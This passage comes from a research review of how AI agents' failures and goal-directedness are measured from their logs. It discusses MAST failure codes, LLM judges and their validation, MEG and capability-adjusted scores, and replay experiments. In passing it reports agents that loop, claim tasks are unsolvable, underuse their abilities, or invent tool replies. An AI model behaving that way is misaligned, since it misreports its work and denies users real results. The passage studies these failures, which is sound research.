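Two of MAST's failure types are especially relevant to looping. In its published results, step repetition accounted for 15.7% of failures. Another 12.4% were labelled "unaware of termination conditions", meaning the agents did not recognise that they should stop. These are shares of all labelled failures, so the share of runs that contained a loop may differ.

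In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 logs of agents investigating computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure types with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

But more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs also contained step repetition. An agent may repeat a measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked, as an engineer might. Gemini's failed runs contained less repetition than its successful ones, and Sebin and colleagues took this as a sign that it sometimes stopped checking too early. MAST's step-repetition code evidently covers both looping and reasonable retries in these runs, so its frequency doesn't measure how often agents loop.

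Failures to stop at the right time were more serious. Kimi K2's failed runs more often ended too soon or continued past the point where they should have stopped. It also lost track of the task in about a quarter of its failed runs, often because a minor tool error led it to debug its own investigation scripts instead of the outage.

Sebin and colleagues inconsistently divide the failure types into fatal and recoverable ones. They call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw but later list it as recoverable. They base the division on a comparison of successful and failed runs, which can't establish which failures caused a run to fail.

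MAST has limits for single agents too. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, notes that several of its types can occur only if agents communicate. An agent that never asks for advice can't ignore it, for example, so a low count for those types may not be evidence of how the agent behaves.

### Schemes that also code good behaviour

Most published schemes code failures. When a run has no failure codes, a reader can't tell from the coding whether the agent adapted well or had nothing to adapt to. A few recent schemes also describe useful behaviour.

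The closest code to one for strategy is "successful replanning", one of 14 codes in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), which covers models that zoom in on parts of an image to answer a question. It applies when the model looks in the wrong place, changes where or how it searches, and then finds useful evidence. A separate code, "failure to recover", applies when the model answers without the evidence it needed although it could still have looked for it. The judge must cite events in the log and may not infer good behaviour from a correct answer.

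"Successful replanning" still depends partly on luck. It includes a random change of search that happens to find the object but not a well-reasoned one that finds nothing. The code for informed adaptation avoids this because raters judge whether the change suited the cause, regardless of the result.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has a useful code for exploration, which applies when an agent uses earlier findings to redirect its later searches. A rater can check this by asking whether the later search would have made sense without the earlier finding. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) has a model describe the planning, exploration and verification in each run, as well as the errors.

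Gao and colleagues describe behaviour more broadly, using 120 detailed categories and ten types of action, such as planning, deciding and reflecting. These codes record the kind of activity, not whether it served the goal. In 32 runs of a coding agent, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs but 2.8% in successful ones, perhaps because agents in trouble had more to reflect on.

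*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated way to derive categories. One language model labels incidents in each log, another groups them, and a third combines the categories into an explanation. A fourth maintains the codebook and stops the process when few new categories appear. Across three sets of tasks, the resulting codebooks covered about 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts identified.

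The program also found patterns that the experts' categories did not cover. In one, the agent announced a change of plan that it never carried out. In another, a shopping agent switched between paging through results and starting over, without using what it had seen. The central pattern for one set of tasks was "persistent repetition without adaptation". These patterns are useful candidates for codes, although a language model also judged how well they matched the experts' categories.

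Lu and colleagues tag each category as belonging to successful runs, failed runs or both. For example, coding agents that first explored the codebase and then built a small test that reproduced the bug were more likely to succeed. This is a positive code, but the tag depends on how the runs ended, so a habit that happens to suit the benchmark would receive the same tag as a strategy. None of these schemes directly codes whether the agent would have acted differently if it had expected a different effect.

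### Language models as raters

Most teams cannot read thousands of long logs by hand, so they use language models to apply the codebook. Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching logs, running scanners on them and comparing the results with human labels. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to apply a rubric to many logs and helps researchers refine the rubric. Both tools make mistakes easier to find but do not prevent them.

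Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners often struggle with counts in long logs, and that models can overlook material in the middle of a long input. A researcher can show the model one episode at a time, ask whether it is a loop, and total the answers with an ordinary program, rather than asking the model how many times the agent looped.

Splitting the log can remove context that raters need. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, compared a judge that read the whole run with one that assessed individual steps. The step-level judge agreed less with human raters, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.61, mainly because it was too lenient. A step can look sensible on its own even when the earlier steps show that it is pointless. Raters should therefore see each episode with the goal, the relevant earlier results and a few steps on either side.

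Scanners also sometimes report something that isn't in the log. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the model explain its decision before giving a label and cite the relevant lines. A program can then check that every quotation occurs at the cited step. This catches invented evidence, but a person still has to check whether a genuine quotation supports the label.

The opposite mistake is to miss something the agent made up. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that overlook a call to a tool that never existed, and judges that prefer the longer of two runs even if the extra steps add nothing. It tests for these faults by inserting a made-up call or useless steps into a good run. A researcher could test the codebook the same way, by adding three pointless changes to the task list of a sensible run and checking whether the scanner reports churn.

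Such tests need the original run as a control. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model given only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the fault-free versions exactly as often because the text was the same. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it found every fault of these four kinds and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

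Models may also favour their own output or that of similar models. *Ask Your Advisor* used a judge from the same model family as the advisor it was assessing, so the researchers checked 40 runs by hand. They agreed with the judge on the main failure type in 87.5% of them, though with only 40 runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Using a judge from another family and hiding the name of the model that produced the log are sensible precautions.

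Using several model judges helps find unclear cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. A person should read the episodes on which the judges disagree. Judges may also agree on a wrong label, since Lu and colleagues acknowledge that all leading models may have the same blind spots.

### Validating a scanner and counting

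A validation set should include episodes that the scanner didn't flag as well as ones it did, because otherwise nobody can find out what it missed. The human raters should not see the scanner's labels, and preferably not the final grade either, since an agent's choices look wiser to someone who knows they worked.

Two measures describe the scanner's mistakes. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the faulty tasks in τ-Bench and compared the answers with their own list of 25:

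| Rater | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Counting GPT-5's flags would have overestimated the number of faulty tasks by 40%. The recall figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers checked the tasks starting from an automatically generated list and may have overlooked faults that the models also missed.

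The human list was also open to dispute. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them (kappa = 0.64). Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues about as well as the Amazon team did (kappa = 0.60).

Scanners can do much better on behaviour that is easy to recognise. In the refusal example, Dubois and colleagues reported 99.0% accuracy across their four categories on 400 samples. Only one researcher had labelled the samples, which the team considered acceptable because refusals are fairly objective. Whether a retry was reasonable is more debatable, so that judgement needs several raters. The team then widened one category to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. After a change like this, a scanner should be tested on new held-out cases, because the old ones helped shape the rules.

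Once researchers know how often a scanner is wrong, they can correct its count. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what model judges miss in transaction agents, points to a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a scanner flags 80 of 1,000 episodes as looping. In validation, it found 80% of real loops and wrongly flagged 5% of the other episodes. The corrected share of looping episodes is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%, or 40 episodes. The scanner would have found 32 of these, and its other 48 flags would be false alarms. The corrected total is half the original count, even though a 5% false-alarm rate sounds low.

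The correction works only if the scanner makes the same mistakes on the new logs as it did in validation. A scanner tested on one model's terse logs may raise more false alarms on a model that explains every step at length, so researchers comparing two models should validate the scanner on runs from both.

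## Calculating a goal-directedness score

Counts of coded episodes depend on raters judging whether the agent's actions served its goal in each episode. Researchers have proposed calculating a goal-directedness score instead. One such score measures how well a goal predicts what an agent does, and another measures how much of its ability an agent uses to reach a goal. A related number measures how consistent an agent's mistakes are, and people can easily mistake it for a goal-directedness score.

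### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To calculate MEG, a researcher assumes a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is), derives the behaviour it predicts, and measures how much better than chance that prediction is.

Suppose the shop agent's uploads often fail, and the cause is equally likely to be a busy server or an image that is too large. The agent can wait and resend the same file, which works only if the server was busy, or shrink the image and send it immediately, which works only if the image was too large. The assigned goal is to publish the product, so success is worth +1 and failure −1. This case has the same structure as MacDermott and colleagues' example, in which a mouse can go left or right and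 there is cheese on one side.

The prediction can't simply be that the agent always picks the better action, because a single mistake would then rule out the goal completely. MacDermott and colleagues instead use a whole range of predictions, from random behaviour to perfect behaviour. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing about the agent except how well it pursues the goal. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. For a single decision, this gives:

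probability of an action = e^(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ sum of the same term for all available actions

β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always chooses the better action. At β = 0.693, the response that fits the cause has a weight of e^0.693 = 2 and the other has a weight of e^−0.693 = 0.5, so the predicted probability of the fitting response is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.

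The researcher then picks the β that predicts the agent best and calculates:

MEG = average log of the probability predicted for the agent's actions − log of their probability under random choice

If the agent chooses the fitting response 80% of the time, the best β is 0.693, and the score is:

MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

An agent that always chose the fitting response would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a random agent would score 0.

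MEG can be read as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A score of 0.19 for one decision is weak evidence. Ten such independent decisions add up to 1.9, which favours goal pursuit over random action by about 7 to 1. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

In longer tasks, the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. A program then searches for the best β by trial, raising it if the real agent achieves more than the predicted one and lowering it if the real agent achieves less.

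MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal area larger, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. If the agent can't affect the outcome, the score is zero. The agent in the first shop log would therefore score zero for reaching $500, since a payment already on its way was enough to reach that amount.

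### Fitting a goal to a loop

Now suppose an agent always waits and resends the same file, whatever the error. Its score depends on the goal and on which errors occur. These values follow from MacDermott and colleagues' definitions:

| Agent's behaviour | Goal: publish the product (both causes equally common) | Goal: publish the product (image always too large) | Goal: resend the file (both causes equally common) |
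|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits the cause 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always fits the cause | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always resends | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When both causes are equally common, resending is right half the time, and the assigned goal predicts the looping agent's actions no better than a coin toss. But a utility function that rewards resending predicts them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the researcher may choose any utility function, including one that rewards the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

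The proposed remedy is to define utility over outcomes rather than the agent's actions. If the only outcome is whether the product gets published, there are three utility functions to test: one that ranks publication higher, one that ranks failure higher, and one that ranks them equally. The looping agent scores 0 on all three when both causes are equally common. The outcomes must be chosen carefully, though, because the loop would again look perfectly goal-directed if they also included how often the server had received the original file.

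The third column shows that if the image is always too large, the looping agent gets the maximum score against the assigned goal even though resending never works. This happens because MEG allows negative values of β, so it treats an agent that reliably does the worst thing as just as predictable as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest a variant that makes the score negative when the agent does worse than random. Log readers need that variant, which gives the loop a score of −0.69, because otherwise steps 3 and 4 of the first shop log would count as evidence of goal-directedness. Even the negative score should be interpreted carefully, since the agent was probably stuck rather than trying to keep the product off the shop.

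A high score doesn't rule out habit. A program with two rules, "if busy, wait" and "if too large, shrink", would score 0.69 in both columns for the assigned goal. MEG can therefore distinguish a loop from responses that fit the cause, but it doesn't show whether those responses come from a strategy or a memorised fix.

The score helps with agents that get absorbed in a subgoal. Suppose an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the agent then scores at least as high towards that state as towards the final outcome, provided that the researcher may choose any utility function over each. If the shop agent can affect its sales only through the products on display, a low score for the display therefore rules out a high score for sales. But a high score for the display doesn't show that the score for sales is high, because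 the agent's goal might concern only the photographs.

### Comparing performance with ability

MEG doesn't account for ability. A clumsy agent that tries hard can get the same score as a skilled agent that hardly tries. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare each agent with what its own abilities allow:

score = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance its abilities allow − random performance)

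Take five blocks that are 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 cm tall. The model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the two tallest make 18.0 cm. Suppose the model measures well enough to find the two tallest every time when it makes full use of that ability, but its towers average only 16.5 cm:

score = (16.5 − 15.0) ÷ (18.0 − 15.0) = 0.5

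The model achieved half the improvement over chance that it was capable of. If a second model were less accurate at measuring, so that its abilities allowed a tower of only 17.0 cm, the same 16.5 cm tower would score 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the model fully used its ability, and a negative score means it did worse than random. A score clearly above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated what the model could do.

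The performance a model's abilities allow is the hardest number to obtain. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability in a separate, smaller task. For the tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and measured its errors. Each simulation then added errors drawn from these measurements to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and recorded their true height. The attainable height was the average over 10,000 simulations.

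They used four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The abilities for cognitive effort, plus building a given arrangement |
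| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then choose and build | All of these |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one the model had chosen, and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear in the reply as a distraction.

Everitt and colleagues ran each of their eight models 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to fall a little short of full goal-directedness in the two tasks that required measuring, though the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the other models clearly fell short in at least some tasks. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general property.

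The score also differed from performance. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

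In one published log of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then continued without doing so and built a poor arrangement. Because measuring was also tested separately, we can say that the model didn't use its ability here. A reader who had only this log might conclude that it couldn't measure accurately.

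Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did worse than its abilities allowed.

These results come from models of early 2025. They also leave out reasoning models, an important group, because the ones the researchers tried often invented the environment's replies. Today's models may well score differently.

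The method has a more lasting weakness for detecting looping. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which the model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models and occasional for the smaller ones. But a log reader wants to detect runs that go in circles until they reach the limit, and these would not lower the score because they are excluded.

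The score also assumes that a model tries harder in a small task than in a large one. If it is equally careless in both, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and the score will be too high. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or a low score may reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. A model may also score low because it is balancing the assigned goal against one from its training, such as keeping answers short.

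### Consistent and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something different, which they call error-incoherence. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into a consistent part and a variable part. The consistent part, called bias, is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. The variable part, called variance, is how widely the results spread around their own average. Then:

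error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

By the mug formula from earlier, a shop with 30 mugs in stock should order 18. Suppose three agents face this decision many times:

| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 in half the runs, 28 in the other half | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 18 in half the runs, 38 in the other half | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

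The first two agents are equally far from the right number on average, but the first always makes the same mistake, while the second's mistakes cancel out. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a project's tests each attempt passed and compared that record with a perfect one. For multiple-choice questions, they used a formula with the same structure, based on probabilities. They normally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

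Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper associates consistent error with pursuit of the wrong goal and variable error with accidents. But a missing skill, a faulty tool or a habit would also produce consistent error. The agent that always orders 28 mugs may not be trying to build a larger stock. It may misread the 30 mugs in stock as 20 every time, or its scaffold may suggest 28 as the standard order. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who helped to develop the measure, agreed.

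Variable error doesn't prove the absence of a goal either. The agent that orders 8 or 28 mugs may forecast demand from a different week's sales in each run and choose sensibly given its forecast. Error-incoherence also describes only the composition of the errors, not their size. A model that is almost always right will still have high error-incoherence if its rare mistakes are random.

In a reply to the essay, the paper's team proposed a more precise name, "cross-sample error-consistency", and noted that they had not studied whether errors within one transcript resemble each other. A person reading a log sees this within-transcript consistency. An agent that gets stuck at a different step in each run would loop in every log, but its final results could vary widely and produce high error-incoherence.

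### What a business log supplies

The three calculations have different requirements, and a single log from an open-ended business trial meets few of them:

| Requirement | MEG | Capability-adjusted score | Error-incoherence | One open-ended business log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | A utility function, or a set of them to search | A measurable result to maximise | A correct result | Usually a goal such as profit, but no correct result |
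| Enumerable actions | Yes | Yes, for the random baseline | No | A list of tools, but unlimited emails, prices and orders |
| Repeated runs | Enough decisions to estimate how often the agent takes each action | Yes | Yes, normally at least 30 | No |
| Estimate of ability | No | Yes | No | No |
| Access to the environment | Yes, to work out what each action would lead to | Yes | Yes, to repeat the task | No |

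MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG can't be calculated from observations alone. Logs can show what the agent did, but the researcher also has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a real business, researchers often can't get that information. *Business Arena* (2026), which presents a simulated marketplace for testing agents, notes that real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action.

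Repeating the trial helps only partly. *AhaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, runs its vending-machine business five times per model, far fewer than 30. The first Vending-Bench also used five runs. The environment can also vary. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another business simulation, points out that the simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench reply differently from run to run. Two runs could therefore end differently even if the agent followed the same policy, and error-incoherence would count that difference as the agent's variability.

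No published study appears to have applied any of these calculations to a log from a business trial. According to *AutoVend*, existing tests of agents as sellers judge them mainly by their accumulated economic results. Rescaling such results would not adjust them for capability. In the AutoVend trial, every participant started with 40,000 yuan and the fixed rule finished with 211,000. If we treated these as the random and attainable results, GPT-6.1 Sol would score about 1.6 and Kimi K3 about 0.3. But random trading wouldn't necessarily preserve the starting capital, and the rule's profit isn't an estimate of either model's ability, so these scores would only show who earned more. A proper score would require separate tests of each model's forecasting, bargaining and stock management, and a way to estimate an attainable profit from the results.

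MEG might be usable for a single recurring decision. As an illustration, suppose a log covers 100 mornings of a shop agent deciding whether to order mugs. Stock was low on 50 mornings. The agent ordered on 40 of those mornings and on 10 of the others, so its choice matched the need 80% of the time. If the reader knows the demand and can treat each morning as a separate decision worth the same amount, the score is again 0.19 per decision. A program that ordered exactly when stock was low would get the maximum score of 0.69.

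*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate an agent's empowerment, meaning how strongly it can influence what happens next, from records of its text and actions. This measure needs less information about the goal and comes closer to working with ordinary logs. But an agent can have a great deal of influence over a shop without using that influence for the owner's goal, so empowerment can't replace a goal-directedness score.

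### Can a score measure goals at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective, partly because goals are underspecified. A mouse running towards some cheese may want this piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each version is a different goal, and adding conditions produces endless others. The same problem arises when an owner asks for "at least $500". The utility function, and therefore the score, depends on whether unsold stock counts and whether the agent may mislead a supplier.

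In the cliff experiment, for example, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area, but the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares. Its score for the actual goal fell, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because a narrower goal, consisting only of those squares, explained its behaviour better. The agent's behaviour could not show whether it "really" had the wider goal or the narrower one.

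Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Searching carefully and wandering at random are equally good there, so behaviour can't reveal whether the mouse wants cheese. MEG scores every behaviour zero because the mouse can't affect the outcome. That seems reasonable, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available in this maze. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the mouse lacks the goal. Similarly, a diligent shop agent would score zero if the publishing tool rejected every request.

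They think Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for ability could, in theory, solve some of these problems. If an agent can't do better than random, the attainable result equals the random result, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score. Having no score is better than having a misleading one, but it still doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the goal.

Another objection is that MEG models one agent and treats everything else as its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. One mouse might walk away from the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell or because it is bluffing. The available methods for handling several agents become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This problem affects the competitive vending trials, where GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent price cut made sense only because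 of what its rivals had agreed to charge.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits the agent, not a property of the agent itself. Supporters can reply that a useful approximation is enough, and Rajcic and Søgaard are open to that as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where appropriate. Their disagreement with MacDermott and colleagues is also smaller than it seems, because MEG is based on Dennett's view that a goal is something that helps an observer predict behavior. On that view, the score has to depend on which goal and outcomes the observer chooses, and researchers should publish those choices with the score.

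Arghal and colleagues respond to such objections by supplementing behaviour with probes, which are programs trained to read information such as an agent's position or next moves from its internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether another program could tell from a network's final weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This isn't a direct test of Arghal and colleagues' method, which reads a model's activity while it is working. A reader who has only a log can't use either method, because both need access to the model's internals.

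*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) is a mathematical analysis of what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment, assuming that the agent has a model of how the world works and chooses what it expects to be best.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients with high or normal blood pressure. It knows exactly how each treatment works out in the patients it normally sees. Then every patient also starts taking a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit everything observed so far. In one, treatment A would succeed in 80% of the new cases and treatment B in 20%. In the other, A would succeed in 40% and B in 80%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has unlimited data on its past behaviour still can't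 tell which treatment it will choose, because the AI could believe either model.

The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know the goal. The AI may have learned to pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, such as a good test result. Unless the observer assumes something about how closely the two are related, the AI's past behaviour doesn't limit what it might prefer in the new situation. Similarly, if a shop agent's sales and balance have always risen together, the observer can't tell from its log which of the two it would choose if a sale lost money.

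Some of Bellot and colleagues' results are positive. Past behaviour sometimes lets an observer rule out a choice in a new situation, especially if that situation resembles common cases in the old data. If the observer can assume that the agent's real goal and the assigned one usually agree, they can still infer some limits on its preferences. Observing the agent in several different environments narrows the possibilities further.

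*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer can reconstruct an agent's model of the world from its policy if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the goals require more steps. But the observer has to know what the agent would do for many goals, and a business log records only what it did for one. The result also gives no useful information about agents that can only pursue immediate outcomes.

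## Re-running the agent under changed conditions

The first shop log records only what the agent did, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would still have shrunk the rejected image if shrinking it could not help. To test this, a researcher can restore the agent to the moment after the error, change one thing, run it many times from there, and compare those runs with others in which nothing changed.

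### Restarting from a saved point

The restart has to bring back both the model's prompt and the state of the environment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, to test whether a model could repair another agent's failed run by replacing a single action. Their program repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then carries out the new action and lets the agent finish the task five times. In the control condition, which they call a placebo, the program puts back the agent's own action and again lets it finish five times:

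causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the agent's own action

If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the old action, the repair raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, an analyst would attribute all 80 points to the new action, even though the agent sometimes succeeds on a second try with the old one.

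*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which treats a run as a chain of causes, notes that re-running one step also re-runs every later step at which the model chooses at random. If a researcher changes step 3 and the run succeeds, the cause may be a lucky choice at step 6. Comparing one changed run with one unchanged run can't rule this out, but comparing averages over many of each can.

A researcher can't restore a real shop to an earlier point in the run, because actions such as emailing a supplier can't be undone. But with the complete prompt and access to the same model, the researcher can still sample the agent's next action without carrying it out. This takes little compute and works on ordinary logs, as long as they record the exact prompt.

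### Four changes and what they predict

| Change | In the shop | An agent with a strategy | An agent acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | The shop now accepts images of any size. | Publishes the original image | Shrinks it first anyway |
| Make a resource useless | The owner stops selling mugs tonight. | Stops ordering blank mugs | Keeps ordering them |
| Change the goal | The owner wants to clear old stock instead of raising the balance. | Drops the new mug and discounts old products | Publishes the new mug |
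| Delete a memory | The image error disappears from the prompt. | Sends the failed command again, but not while the error is visible | Sends it about equally often either way |

The second change resembles the devaluation tests on rats. The results of the fourth are easy to misread, because the strategic agent is the one that repeats itself after the change removes its only reason not to.

Researchers have tried versions of these changes on other kinds of agents. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from there, keeping everything earlier the same. It attributes any later difference to the missing document. This inference is sound only if the model always responds the same way to the same prompt, or if there are enough runs to average out chance.

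*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) changes the user's stated goal and re-runs the agent with the same random numbers the model used to pick its words in the original run. This estimates what the agent would have done in that particular run, rather than what it does on average, but the researcher needs control over the model's sampling.

### Deleting the record of a call

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents repeat calls because they have forgotten making them. They took 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks. Each history ended just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. The researchers made two versions of each, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was removed.

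They chose the 300 points before sampling, so they could not favour points where the effect was large. They balanced runs that looped and runs that didn't. After they weighted the two groups by how common each was, the difference was still 44.3 points.

So losing a record can cause a repeat, and this agent does not simply repeat its last call regardless of its input. The experiment doesn't explain loops that occur while the record is still present, and the same agent looped in 29.0% of the runs in which it had its full history.

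A follow-up gives a better idea of how the agent used the record. Chen and colleagues compared 150 points where the agent had looped with the 80 reasonable retries mentioned earlier. These are the shares of samples in which the agent made the call:

| What the prompt contained | Looping points | Reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| History before the first call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
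| The same, plus a note with the result it would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the first call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the later decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

The record cut repeats from 53.3% to 16.5% at looping points, but only from 64.8% to 51.7% at reasonable retries. An agent that avoided everything already in its prompt should have reduced both about equally, so this one was at least partly sensitive to whether another call might be useful. However, the two sets of points come from different situations, so other differences between them may have contributed.

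The table also offers a clue about loops that forgetting can't explain. The agent hardly ever repeated a call right after making it. At looping points later in the run, it did so more than three times as often, even though the record of the call was still in the prompt. The record seems to influence the agent less as more text follows it, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

The wording of the record made little difference. In a separate test, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and result, and 43.3% with no record.

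### Navigating to a goal, with and without a door

Arghal and colleagues changed the environment instead of the memory. They made 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares a side and from completely open to maze-like, and ran a GPT-OSS-20B agent ten times on each. Because the whole grid was visible, a program could calculate every shortest path and check each move against them. The share of optimal moves averaged 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in the mazes.

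We'd expect performance to decline with difficulty in an agent that pursues a goal with limited ability, but also in almost any system that can partly solve mazes. The researchers therefore made changes that kept the difficulty the same. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's success rate or its share of optimal moves.

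This counts against a habit tied to one layout, such as always heading for the lower right corner. It is weaker evidence against a general preference for moving right. If the goals lay in all directions, that preference would help on some grids and hurt on others, so rotating every grid could leave the average score unchanged. A stricter test would measure how much each grid's score rose or fell.

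The experiments with keys were more revealing. After the researchers removed the locked door, the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Another kind of grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues also ran the two-path grids without a key. The agent reached the goal in 75.5% of those runs and in 71.4% of the runs with a key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the agent preferred the path with the key is stronger, provided that it had no preference for that path before the key was added.

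The 75% should also be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because in open space roughly half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. Wrong moves did bring the agent closer to the key more often than that baseline.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent went after a key that opened nothing because the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent was influenced by its instructions, which included a long explanation of keys and doors and the statement that it "must pick up the key" before it could open a door. Rerunning the grids that had no door, with that passage deleted, would help to separate the two explanations.

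### What the probes added

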